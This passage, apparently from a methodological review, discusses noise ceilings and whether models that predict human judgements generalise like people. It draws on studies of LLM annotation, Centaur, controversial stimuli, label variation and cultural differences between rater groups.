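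A researcher can average a model's answers over option orders and labels that don't affect people's answers, because this removes variation that people don't show. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) automates this by reversing or shuffling the options. Wordings that do affect people's answers have to match those in the human data, because averaging over them would remove part of what the model should predict.

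It is often unclear which kind a rewording belongs to. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of an instruction changed a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms changed them by only about three points, which could have been chance. The researchers intended every version to mean the same, but without people's answers to the same versions, we can't tell how much of the change is unhumanlike. Some of it may be due to the texts being labelled. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that a model's labels generally varied more between prompts on texts where human coders disagreed, though the strength and even the direction of this relationship differed between models.

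### How researchers collect the human answers

People's answers also depend on whether they were asked for something specific. Ten people told to underline the main claim of an article will probably agree with each other more than ten people who underline whatever they want to remember. The noise ceiling would then be higher for the first group, even though the article is the same.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tried to measure agreement between people who had no instructions. The study used 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made on 120 web documents for their own purposes, using a platform run by one of the researchers. The platform hides other readers' highlights unless someone turns them on. The researchers then asked 18 language models to rank each document's sentences by importance and kept the top fifth.

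Two people may highlight the same sentences because both mark a lot near the beginning. The researchers therefore calculated how much overlap to expect if each chosen sentence were swapped for another of similar position and length, and subtracted this from the actual overlap. On a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model contributes 14. Two readers have 4.1 of these in common, which is 0.6 more than expected. Dividing that excess by 14 gives a score of 0.040. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 have 8.7 in common, 2.8 more than expected, for a score of 0.203. That pair is unusually close, but the median for all pairs of models, 0.093, is more than twice the readers' score.

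The readers' score of 0.040 is a human baseline that a model could exceed. On 15 documents with enough readers, the sentences favoured by a group of six readers predicted another reader's highlights with a score of about 0.056, and larger groups did no better. Nakayashiki and Watanabe use this score as the ceiling. The best model scored 0.047, or 84% of the ceiling, and the median model reached 37%. The 84% is uncertain because the ceiling comes from only 15 documents and the best of the 18 models probably scored well partly by luck.

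The low ceiling may partly reflect the readers' different purposes. One may have marked sentences to quote, while another may have marked sentences to look up later. Nakayashiki and Watanabe argue that giving people the same instructions makes them agree more, so studies with paid crowdworkers compare models with an unusually uniform group. But they did not ask crowdworkers to mark the same documents, so the size of this effect on people is unknown.

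The purpose of the task affected GPT-5.4's choices much more than its wording did. Paraphrasing the instructions preserved 91% of the model's agreement with its own earlier choices, but asking it to predict which sentences a reader would mark, instead of which were most important, preserved only 39%. The prediction prompt also sounds closer to what the readers were doing, yet it lowered the model's agreement with them from 0.030 to 0.023. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) reports the same pattern from earlier work, so the prompt that best describes the human task isn't always the one that best predicts the human answers.

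Another difference is that only the models ranked their sentences. The median reader had marked about one and a half times as many sentences as the comparison allowed, and the researchers dropped the extra ones at random, with no way to tell which the reader valued most. When they cut the models' choices in the same way, the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which halved the gap between models and readers. The readers might have agreed more with each other if the platform had asked them to rank their highlights. The comparison also excluded about 80% of the reader-document pairs, because the reader had marked less than a fifth of the document.

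The same highlights can also provide a different target. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) splits each document's readers into two halves and uses the 15% of sentences marked by the most people in one half as the target. Someone who highlighted only two sentences can contribute to that count. Because this target describes a group, its ceiling is not comparable with the 0.056 for predicting a single reader.

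## Whether a score near the ceiling carries over to novel inputs

Researchers often want a model that can predict what people will do in untested situations. A model that scores near the noise ceiling on familiar items seems able to do this, because if it behaves like people on those items, it should presumably behave like them on new ones.

A model can score near the ceiling on the inputs tested and still behave unlike people on new ones. Suppose people and a computer program hear lists of four digits and repeat them. Both get almost every list right, so the program reaches the ceiling. With lists of 20 digits, most people would fail and the program would still be perfect. This difference doesn't show up on the short lists, because any model that remembers at least four digits gives the same answers to them.

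### Why different models can get the same score

Models that make the same predictions about every item in a test get the same score, however much they differ on other items. In *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2023), nine language models came close to this. The simplest model relied on how often pairs of words occur together, and the most successful was GPT-2, a neural network from 2019.

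The researchers took 90 random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit. Ten people judged each pair, choosing the sentence they would be more likely to come across, and each model's answer was the sentence it gave the higher probability. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers predicted each person's choice from the majority of the other nine. No model scored significantly below this ceiling, and none was significantly better than another.

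The models tied partly because they mostly agreed. On average, two models favoured the same sentence in 84.5% of pairs, so they differed on about 14. Even if one model matched an 80% majority of people on all 14, it would score only nine points higher than the other.

A low ceiling also makes ties more likely, because each wrong prediction lowers the score less. Suppose one model always gives the majority's answer to yes/no items, and another gives the minority's answer on one item in five. If 90% of people agree on every item, the models match 90% and 74% of responses. If only 60% agree, they match 60% and 56%. With 200 responses, the worse model would do at least as well as the better one about 13% of the time at 60% agreement, and almost never at 90%. With 2,000 responses, this would almost never happen at either level.

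More data doesn't always separate the models, though, because researchers often adjust each model to the human data before scoring it. Avitan and Golan (2025) examined this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 20 neural networks and 4.5 million human judgements of which of three photographs was the odd one out. People agree only moderately on this task, with the majority choice of 29 people matching a thirtieth person's choice 67.8% of the time.

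The researchers fitted each network to the human judgements, then used it to generate artificial judgements that varied as much as people's do. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial judgements from scratch and checked which one best predicted judgements of images left out of the fitting. The network that had generated the data should have come first every time, but even with millions of judgements it came first less than 80% of the time.

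Some networks came first too often and others too rarely, so the mistakes were partly systematic. Avitan and Golan trace them mainly to the fitting, which changes which images a network treats as similar. The images in the final test were new to the fitted networks but came from the same collection as the others. New items of a familiar kind may not be enough to tell models apart.

### Sentences that make models disagree

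Controversial stimuli are inputs that researchers choose or create because models make conflicting predictions about them. If two models give opposite answers to a two-option question, at most one can match the answer most people give.

Golan and colleagues searched a large collection of Reddit sentences for 360 controversial pairs, ten for each pairing of the nine models. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave a higher probability to the question about Vernon Roche, a video-game character. ELECTRA, another neural network, ranked the sentence about rust higher, as did all ten people. Six of the nine models fell significantly below the ceiling on the controversial pairs.

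The researchers then replaced words one at a time to produce sentences on which the models disagreed even more. GPT-2 favoured "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" over "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people chose the second. On these artificial pairs, every model except GPT-2 fell significantly below the ceiling.

The models are old, and current ones would probably not be fooled by the antelope example. The result still counts against assuming that a score on familiar items carries over to new ones, because the same models had shown no significant shortfall on random sentences. The random-sentence result was itself weak evidence of a match, since the statistical test compared only ten groups of people.

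### Images that robust classifiers disagree about

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes that would otherwise make the network misclassify them. Several earlier studies had found that this training makes networks resemble human vision more closely in some respects.

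When earlier researchers made controversial images, which two classifiers label differently, people often couldn't recognise anything in them. A classifier that has to name an object in a meaningless pattern may give an odd answer even if it classifies real objects correctly. Reznik and colleagues therefore used an image generator trained on photographs. A search program adjusted the generator's inputs until one classifier favoured, say, "lion" and another favoured "race car". The researchers made 1,008 images this way, using all six pairings of four classifiers.

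Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two categories and saying how sure they were, so each image received ten judgements. On the images that targeted it, each classifier matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices. The majority choice of the other nine people who judged the same image matched 85.0% to 86.8%.

The test's design makes the scores near 50% less striking. When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person picks one, exactly one classifier matches that person, so the pair must average 50% whatever people choose. All four classifiers appeared in the same number of pairings, so their scores must also average 50%, and they do.

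But the test did not force any single classifier to score 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, even on images that targeted it. With real people, none of the four classifiers did much better than its rivals, and each was right only about half the time even on images where all ten people agreed.

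The classifiers' confidence contained slightly more information than their choices. A score that also considers how sure the person and the classifier were ranges from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship. Two of the four classifiers scored significantly above zero, at 0.10 and 0.15, but both were still far below the ceiling.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that the researchers had not used to make or select the images. Nothing forced their scores towards 50%:

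| Prediction of a person's choice, all 1,008 images | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Average of the 17 classifiers | 67.3% |
| Best of the 17 classifiers | 73.2% |
| Another person (human baseline) | 81.3% |
| Majority of other people (lower bound on the ceiling) | 85.9% |
| Majority including that person (upper bound) | 88.1% |

The average classifier scored about halfway between guessing and the lower bound, and even the best one did worse than a single person. Classifiers that resisted tampering better did not match people significantly more often.

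The comparison still favours people somewhat. The 17 classifiers were trained in broadly the same way as the four that the images targeted, so they may have some of the same weaknesses. Nobody had searched for images that would mislead a particular person. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have similar blind spots, which are hard to find because a search program can't query someone's visual system thousands of times.

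The images are also unusual by design, so these scores don't show how often the classifiers would disagree with people about ordinary photographs. The researchers didn't first establish that the classifiers were at the human ceiling on such photographs, either. The study shows that accuracy and resistance to tampering don't guarantee humanlike categories. Golan and colleagues' study tests more directly whether ceiling scores carry over to new items, because it used the same models and the same question on both kinds of sentences.

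### Predicting people in new experiments

Controversial stimuli are deliberately difficult. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports an easier test, in which the model, Centaur, had to predict behaviour in experiments missing from its training data. Centaur is one of the models whose moral judgements changed less than people's in Schröder and colleagues' rewording test.

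Centaur is a general language model, Llama 3.1 70B, with extra training on Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. A typical transcript gives the instructions, then lists what the participant saw, chose and was told on each trial. Centaur was trained to predict only the participants' responses.

The researchers first tested Centaur on people it had not seen, using the 10% of participants they had kept out of the training data. They then tried experiments with a new story, a new structure or a new subject. The scores are average losses in nats, so lower is better:

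| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 | The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Choosing magic carpets | The story, which had involved spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Learning which of three options pays best | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. The cognitive models are psychologists' theories of particular tasks, and Centaur beat them in all but one of the Psych-101 experiments that had such a model.

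The new experiments differed from the training data to varying degrees. Psych-101 already included tasks with two options and tasks with more than three, so a three-option task was not very different. The logical reasoning experiment differed more, because the researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. But if every response there was a choice among five options, as in the law school admission test that inspired the questions, assigning equal probabilities would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. The result therefore shows that Centaur improved on Llama, but not that its predictions were good.

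#### A score above the ceiling

Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling for two of the experiments in Psych-101, one about risky choices and one about choosing between money now and money later. Centaur scored well above the ceiling in both. Most of the other experiments were unsuitable for estimating a ceiling because each choice depends on what happened earlier in the session.

This was possible because Centaur's input included each participant's earlier choices, which were not used to calculate the ceiling. As in the example of the two towns, the limit can be higher for a model that has information about who is answering.

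When the researchers had Centaur predict each response without seeing the participant's earlier ones, it did about as well as the cognitive models and reached roughly half of the ceiling. Much of its advantage in these two experiments therefore came from the participants' earlier behaviour. Using that behaviour is legitimate, but it leaves open how much Centaur's predictions depend on the task.

### Removing the instructions

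Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that Centaur relies too heavily on patterns in people's past choices. They found that it could beat the cognitive models even when the prompt didn't describe any task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when the past choices were missing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. In one version they removed the instructions, in another they removed everything except the choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the choices.

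Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the rest of the transcript showed a participant who was clearly not following it. Someone predicting that participant's next choice would sensibly ignore it too. Centaur also did significantly worse with every altered prompt than with the full one, so it was using some of the missing information.

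Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger version of this test. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments for eight of them. Their measure has the same form as completeness:

information retained = (loss from guessing − loss with altered prompt) / (loss from guessing − loss with full prompt)

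| Prompt | Information retained |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| Without the task instructions | 0.84 |
| Also with vague placeholders for what participants saw and were told | −0.12 |
| Past choices only, with a list of the possible answers | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, as in Liu and Ding's study. But when a phrase such as "a small white triangle" became "a shape", the models did worse than guessing on average, even though they could still see past choices.

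The large drop may exaggerate how much the models depended on those details. They had never seen placeholders in training, and a score below guessing means they made confident wrong predictions, so the unfamiliar format itself may have caused errors. Models trained on the shortened prompts would give a better estimate of how much can be predicted from past choices.

In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed predictions in the odd-one-out task, where the trials are independent, but it did change them in an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, where each offer depends on the previous answer. A model that only continued a run of button presses would probably not show this difference. Together, these tests suggest that models of this kind use what participants saw, although Oh and Gobet tested their own models, not Centaur.

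*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that the original tests of Centaur weren't severe enough to rule out a bad model, and that Centaur behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to a news article in *Science* (2025), critics noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. The digit recall is a real counterpart to the 20-digit memory test, since a language model can read back a list of almost any length from its prompt.

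A good score on one task doesn't show which mechanism produced it either. The magic-carpet experiment is a version of the two-step task, in which people make two choices in a row and learn which ones lead to rewards. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that other language models, with no special training on the two-step task and only a description of its structure, could fit people's behaviour about as well as Centaur. These models might still make different predictions from Centaur in an experiment that nobody has tried.

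### How the gap between models widens

Oh and Gobet's models also show how little a score on familiar experiments can reveal about new ones. They compared eight of the models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network:

| Experiments | Best model's loss | Worst model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with new participants | 0.509 | 0.537 | 0.028 |
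| 18 new experiments | 0.788 | 1.033 | 0.244 |

The differences between models were nearly nine times larger on the new experiments, where bigger models did clearly better. All 14 models with extra training beat the best ordinary language model on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. A researcher who chose a model by its score on the familiar experiments could easily have picked one that did badly on the new ones.

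Oh and Gobet suggest that the narrow range of scores on familiar experiments means the models have nearly reached the noise ceiling, and that their scores can serve as an estimate of it. But a model's score only shows that the ceiling is at least that high. All the models learned from the same data in similar ways, so they may have missed the same patterns, a possibility that Oh and Gobet also raise.

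Their results with different amounts of training data suggest there was still room to improve. Successive doublings of the data lowered the largest model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. If each further doubling lowered the loss by about four fifths as much as the one before, it would fall by about another 0.03 nats in total. This extrapolation is rough, but 0.03 nats is as large as the whole difference between the eight models.

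Centaur's developers have since tested it on more new tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. On tasks Centaur was not trained on, it predicted people better than the original Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), which is usually considered a small effect.

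That result makes it unlikely that Centaur had only memorised patterns specific to the training experiments. It doesn't fully answer the criticism about instructions, because learning a general pattern, such as people's tendency to repeat rewarded choices, could also improve predictions in new tasks. Predicting better than Llama also doesn't show how close Centaur is to the ceiling for those tasks.

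### Estimating the ceiling again

A ceiling estimated from familiar items may not apply to new ones, because people may agree more or less about them. Suppose a model matches 88% of responses to familiar yes/no items, where the ceiling is 90%, and 60% of responses to new ones. If the ceiling for the new items is 62%, the model is still close to it, but if the ceiling is also 90%, the model has lost most of its advantage over random guessing, which would match 50%.

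The same problem affects the losses in Oh and Gobet's comparison. Their best model's loss rose from 0.509 on familiar experiments to 0.788 on new ones, but the new experiments may have had more options or less predictable participants, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model got worse at predicting people. The wider gap between models is easier to interpret because all eight were tested on the same experiments.

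A model's failure on new items is informative when people largely agree on those items. Reznik and colleagues looked only at choices that people were certain about, which raised the lower bound on the ceiling to around 93%. The targeted classifiers still matched about half of those choices, a gap too large for human inconsistency to explain.

Estimating the ceiling takes more data when people barely agree. On a two-option item that splits a population 60/40, the true ceiling is 60%. In a sample of ten people, the majority answer of the other nine would match each person's answer only about 55% of the time on average, because the majority in a small group often differs from the majority in the population. Including each person's own answer in the majority would raise the figure to about 65%. A model that scored 57% could be above the 55% lower bound and still below the true ceiling.

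If people split 50/50 on a question, either answer matches half of their responses, so agreement with individual choices can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Scoring the models' probabilities still can, because it penalises confidence in either answer.

Individual patterns may also help, if people who disagree about an ambiguous image do so consistently rather than by guessing. Showing them the same images again would help test this. Reznik and colleagues repeated 30 images for each participant, but they used the repeats to check consistency and screen out careless participants, not to set a ceiling for predicting individuals.

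## What counts as humanlike when people disagree

A humanlike model gives the same answer as people when they agree about a new item, but when they disagree, researchers have to decide what the model should match. Some compare the model's answer with the most common human answer, some compare its answers with the distribution of human labels, and some compare it with a particular person. Others ask only that the model differ from people no more than people differ from one another. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

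### Four definitions

Scoring a model against the most common human answer makes the most sense when people disagree mainly because some of them make mistakes. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts majority labels for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic.

A single answer can also suit a contested question if someone has decided in advance what the answer should depend on. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply one set of rules. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, so the majority is a reasonable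 guide to the intended answer.

Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives the range for the noise ceiling, calculated from the agreement rate in the same way as for yes/no questions in a retest:

| Instructions | Agreement between two people | Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) | Highest possible agreement with individuals |
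|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 | 74–85% |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 | 73–84% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 94–97% |

Detailed guidelines raised the ceiling by at least nine points on the same posts. The short definition made no clear difference, apparently because people fell back on their own views. Röttger and colleagues don't think either kind of labelling is better, but they argue that a dataset whose creators never chose between them is hard to use for anything.

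The main objection to using the modal answer is that it drops minority views. Across several related questions, the modal answers may not match any one person's. Suppose three friends each recommend a café if, and only if, they think the food is good and the prices are fair. One thinks both are true and recommends it. Another likes only the food and the third likes only the prices, so neither recommends it. The modal answers are that the food is good, the prices are fair and the café isn't worth recommending. None of the friends gave that set of answers, and it breaks the rule they all follow.

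Plank prefers to compare models with the label distribution. She uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labelling, excluding slips of attention, because "disagreement" suggests that the different views can't all be right. She objects that most papers on learning from varied labels still test their models against a single correct label. Valerio Basile and colleagues similarly argued in 2021 for a "perspectivist turn", in which researchers keep each annotator's labels instead of merging them. A label distribution keeps both readings of an item like the parachute sentence in ChaosNLI, but it doesn't show which answers come from the same person.

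Scoring a model on how well it predicts particular people avoids that problem, and perspectivist researchers often do this. The approach suits a recommendation system or a simulation of named survey respondents. But it requires information about each person, and that information may not help with a new kind of question. A model that imitates one person perfectly may also be unlike most other people.

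Under the loosest standard, a model only has to stay within the range of human differences. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) used this standard to check a language model's labels for what people said in interviews. On five interviews, the model agreed with each of two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The study therefore suggests that the model's labels fall within the range of human variability, but presents this only as a plausibility check. The standard is practical because it needs few annotators and holds a model to the same requirement as the person it would replace. However, it is easier to meet when people disagree more, and it doesn't measure how the model differs from them.

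*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4, a model from 2023, with 112 people who had rated whether a chatbot's replies were safe in 350 conversations. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median rater. It did better than about 81% of individuals, so it was humanlike by the loosest standard. But the average of three people reached 0.72, and the average ratings from two halves of the group correlated at 0.95, which puts the ceiling at about 0.99.

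GPT-4's differences from people also followed a pattern. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on something like medicine or relationships. In 21 conversations it was stricter than the majority, usually because the chatbot had stereotyped a group or hadn't objected to a hateful remark. A single person's habits may be just as firm, but different people's habits partly cancel out in a group, while a hundred copies of GPT-4 would mostly repeat the same ones.

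### Two ways to sort buttons

Suppose people learn to put red square buttons in the left jar and blue round buttons in the right. Half of them sort by colour and half by shape, but nobody can tell who uses which rule, because both rules give the same answer for every familiar button. Then they get ten new buttons, all red and round. The colour-sorters put all ten in the left jar and the shape-sorters put all ten in the right, so each button splits people 50/50.

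A model that flips a coin for each button matches every one of these distributions exactly. But it puts all ten in the same jar with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 512 attempts, whereas every person does so every time. Here are its results beside those of two other models:

| Model | Jensen-Shannon distance for each button | Average agreement with a person | Chance of following one rule throughout | Expected loss for the whole series (nats) |
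|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sorts by colour | 0.46 | 50% | 100% | infinite |
| Flips a coin for each button | 0 | 50% | 0.2% | 6.93 |
| Picks a rule at random and keeps to it | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.69 |

Scores for single buttons can't distinguish the last two models because they don't measure how consistent each person is. The loss for the whole series does distinguish them, because the coin-flipper gives each of the 1,024 possible series the same probability, while the rule-picker gives a probability of one half to each of the two series that people produce.

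The four definitions give different results for these models. When people split evenly, there is no modal answer, but if 51% of them sorted by colour, only the model that always sorts by colour would match the modal answer. The coin-flipper and the rule-picker both match the label distribution. All three models are within the range of human differences, because each agrees with a person on half of the buttons on average, as two people do. But two people agree on either all ten buttons or none, while the coin-flipper agrees with a given person on between three and seven buttons about 89% of the time.

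No model can predict a particular person's first answer better than chance, because the familiar buttons don't reveal which rule that person follows. A model built with both rules can predict the other nine answers from the first, while the coin-flipper still gets only half of those nine right.

Combining "not" with a word like "every" can make a sentence ambiguous. "He didn't eat every biscuit" could mean that he ate some of them or none. According to *Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence* (2013), a 2007 experiment by Han, Lidz and Musolino found a similar pattern among Korean speakers, who differed from one another in how they judged such sentences but were each consistent. The researchers propose that two grammars coexist in the population. The grammars place the verb at different heights in the sentence's structure, but the verb comes last either way, so the word order that children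 hear doesn't show which grammar is right.

The cause of the split is in dispute. *Endogenous or exogenous?*, a reply to later work by the same researchers, argues that the split could come from learners' experience as well as from something internal to them. Whatever the cause, a model that matched the shares of Korean speakers on each sentence but switched grammars between sentences would not behave like any of the speakers.

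### Which humans

Every one of these definitions depends on whose answers the researcher collects. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared a GPT model's average answers to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and among the farthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The model tended to match a country's answers less closely the more culturally distant the country was from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries that had a measure of this distance.

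The samples average about 1,450 people per country, so sampling noise can't explain much of this pattern. On some dimensions of the survey, though, the model's answers were unlike those of any country, so the pattern doesn't mean that it answered just like an American.

Atari and colleagues also used a task that different populations tend to approach differently. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people choose the two that belong together. Some pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, while others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Pairing hair with beard is more common in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which psychologists call WEIRD. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Newer models may give different answers, but a score for "humanlike" grouping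 would still depend on which country's people the model was compared with.

Researchers often make this choice without discussing it. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites reviews of two computing conferences, which found that 73% of papers at one and 84% at the other focused on Western populations.

The choice also matters within a single country. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the source of the conversations that Movva and colleagues used. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States with a deliberate mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, had each of them rate all 350 conversations, and dropped 19 raters for careless work. A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them, nearly always because the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. A model that always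 matched the crowd's majority would therefore score 100% against that majority and 66% against the expert.

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares crowd and expert labels and finds that their disagreements follow patterns in the conversations' content and structure and in the reasons for the ratings. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the crowd's departures from the expert as random errors.

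The ceiling changes with the group as well. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured how well DICES raters agreed with others of the same ethnicity and gender, using Krippendorff's alpha. Treating alpha as the reliability of one rater and applying the Spearman-Brown formula gives these approximate ceilings:

| Group | Raters | Alpha | Ceiling for the group's average | Ceiling with nine raters |
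|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A model that correlated at 0.5 with the averages of both Latine women and Asian women would reach 56% of the ceiling for the first group and 78% for the second. The true ceilings are probably somewhat higher, because alpha counts differences in strictness as disagreement, even though those differences don't affect these correlations.

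The differences between these small groups may be partly due to chance. None of the four alphas remained statistically significant after Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The evidence is stronger in their other dataset, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were. Alpha was 0.177 among Western Europeans aged 18 to 30 and 0.033 among people aged 30 to 50 in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries), and both results remained significant after the correction. These alphas give ceilings of about 0.42 and 0.18 for predicting one person's ratings. Careless answers or unfamiliar material could also have lowered the Sinosphere group's figures.

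Choosing a demographic group doesn't settle whom a model should match, because the group's members also differ from one another. Movva and colleagues found that individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107 across the whole panel and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups. They couldn't tell whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others. A random set of raters as small as the group of Latine women could have produced a correlation anywhere between 0.44 and 0.64.

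### Whether there is anything definite to match

If people differ this much, "generalises like a human" may seem to have no clear meaning. If it means giving the same answer as people to every input, including new ones, then people must share a single function, or rule from inputs to answers. With the buttons there are two such functions, and neither is more human than the other. Blending them button by button produces the coin-flipper, which behaves like nobody. Atari and colleagues similarly call it misleading to treat "humans" as a single category.

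Linguists have had much the same argument about second-language learners. *The 'Comparative Logic' and Why We Need to Explain Interlanguage Grammars* responds to the objection that native speakers vary too much to serve as a standard for learners. It argues that variation between and within speakers is normal, that linguistic theories can account for it, and that better sampling would reduce some of the difficulty.

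The same reply works for models. Even when people follow different functions, a definite proportion of them follows each one, so a researcher can check whether a model produces each pattern of answers as often as people do. In the button example, the rule-picker matches people by putting ten buttons in the left jar half the time and ten in the right jar half the time, while the coin-flipper does not match them.

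The target is still well defined if people make mistakes. If everyone broke their own rule on 5% of buttons, only about 60% of people would put all ten in the same jar, and the lowest possible loss for the whole series would rise from 0.69 to about 2.68 nats. The coin-flipper's loss would still be 6.93 nats.

People can also differ by degree rather than fall into distinct groups. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* describes an experiment in which Ewa Dąbrowska asked Polish adults to add a case ending to invented nouns. The endings are highly predictable from a noun's gender, yet individual scores ranged from 29% to 100%, and people with larger vocabularies did better. A model that always chose the right ending would match the most accurate speakers, but a humanlike population of simulated speakers would have to include some who often chose the wrong one.

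This way of defining the target distinguishes behaving like one possible person from simulating a group of people. A model that always sorts by colour behaves like a possible person, which may be enough for a chatbot. But it is a poor simulation of a hundred people because it leaves out variation that people show, as do the simulated survey respondents who repeat themselves too consistently.

Checking whole patterns takes more data than checking single items. Ten yes/no items have 1,024 possible patterns, and a few hundred people are too few to estimate reliably how often each occurs. It is simpler to check how often the same person gives matching answers to a pair of items. Every person uses the same jar for any two of the new buttons, while the coin-flipper does so half the time. The pairwise check requires knowing which answers came from the same person, which is one reason to follow Plank's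 advice and publish each annotator's labels.

### Answers that depend on the occasion

The reply assumes that people already have their rules before they see the task. Framing experiments such as the disease problem show that they don't always. Suppose 80% of people sort by colour when the jars have coloured lids, but only 20% do when the lids have different shapes. At least 60% would then sort by colour with the first set of jars and by shape with the second, so no fixed share of the population are colour-sorters. A researcher can still define a target for each set of jars. But neither target shows what people would do with plain lids, and a claim about generalisation has to cover new situations like that one.

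The reply is also weaker when people have no settled view. Someone who has never thought about red round buttons may put the first one in a jar at random, then put the rest in the same jar to be consistent. If everyone did this, the results would look exactly like those of a population with two firm rules. But a week later, about half of these people would choose the other jar, while people with firm rules would all repeat their choice. Even a perfect match to the patterns within each session would therefore not show that a model had captured a lasting difference between people.

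Other people without a settled view may decide afresh each time, and then a model that chooses at random is the humanlike one. *L2 Acquisition of a Complex Stress Pattern* found both consistent and variable behaviour in the same learners of Khalkha Mongolian. In words with several heavy syllables (roughly, those with long vowels), each learner consistently stressed either the leftmost heavy syllable or the rightmost. In words of three light syllables, the same learner might stress the first, the second or the third on different occasions. A model that always followed one rule would match a learner's consistency on the first type of word but be too consistent on the second.

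Native speakers may also vary in this way. *Eliciting Big Data From Small, Young, or Non-standard Languages* cites the view that adults can keep several grammars at once, so a person who answers consistently on one day may still have more than one rule.
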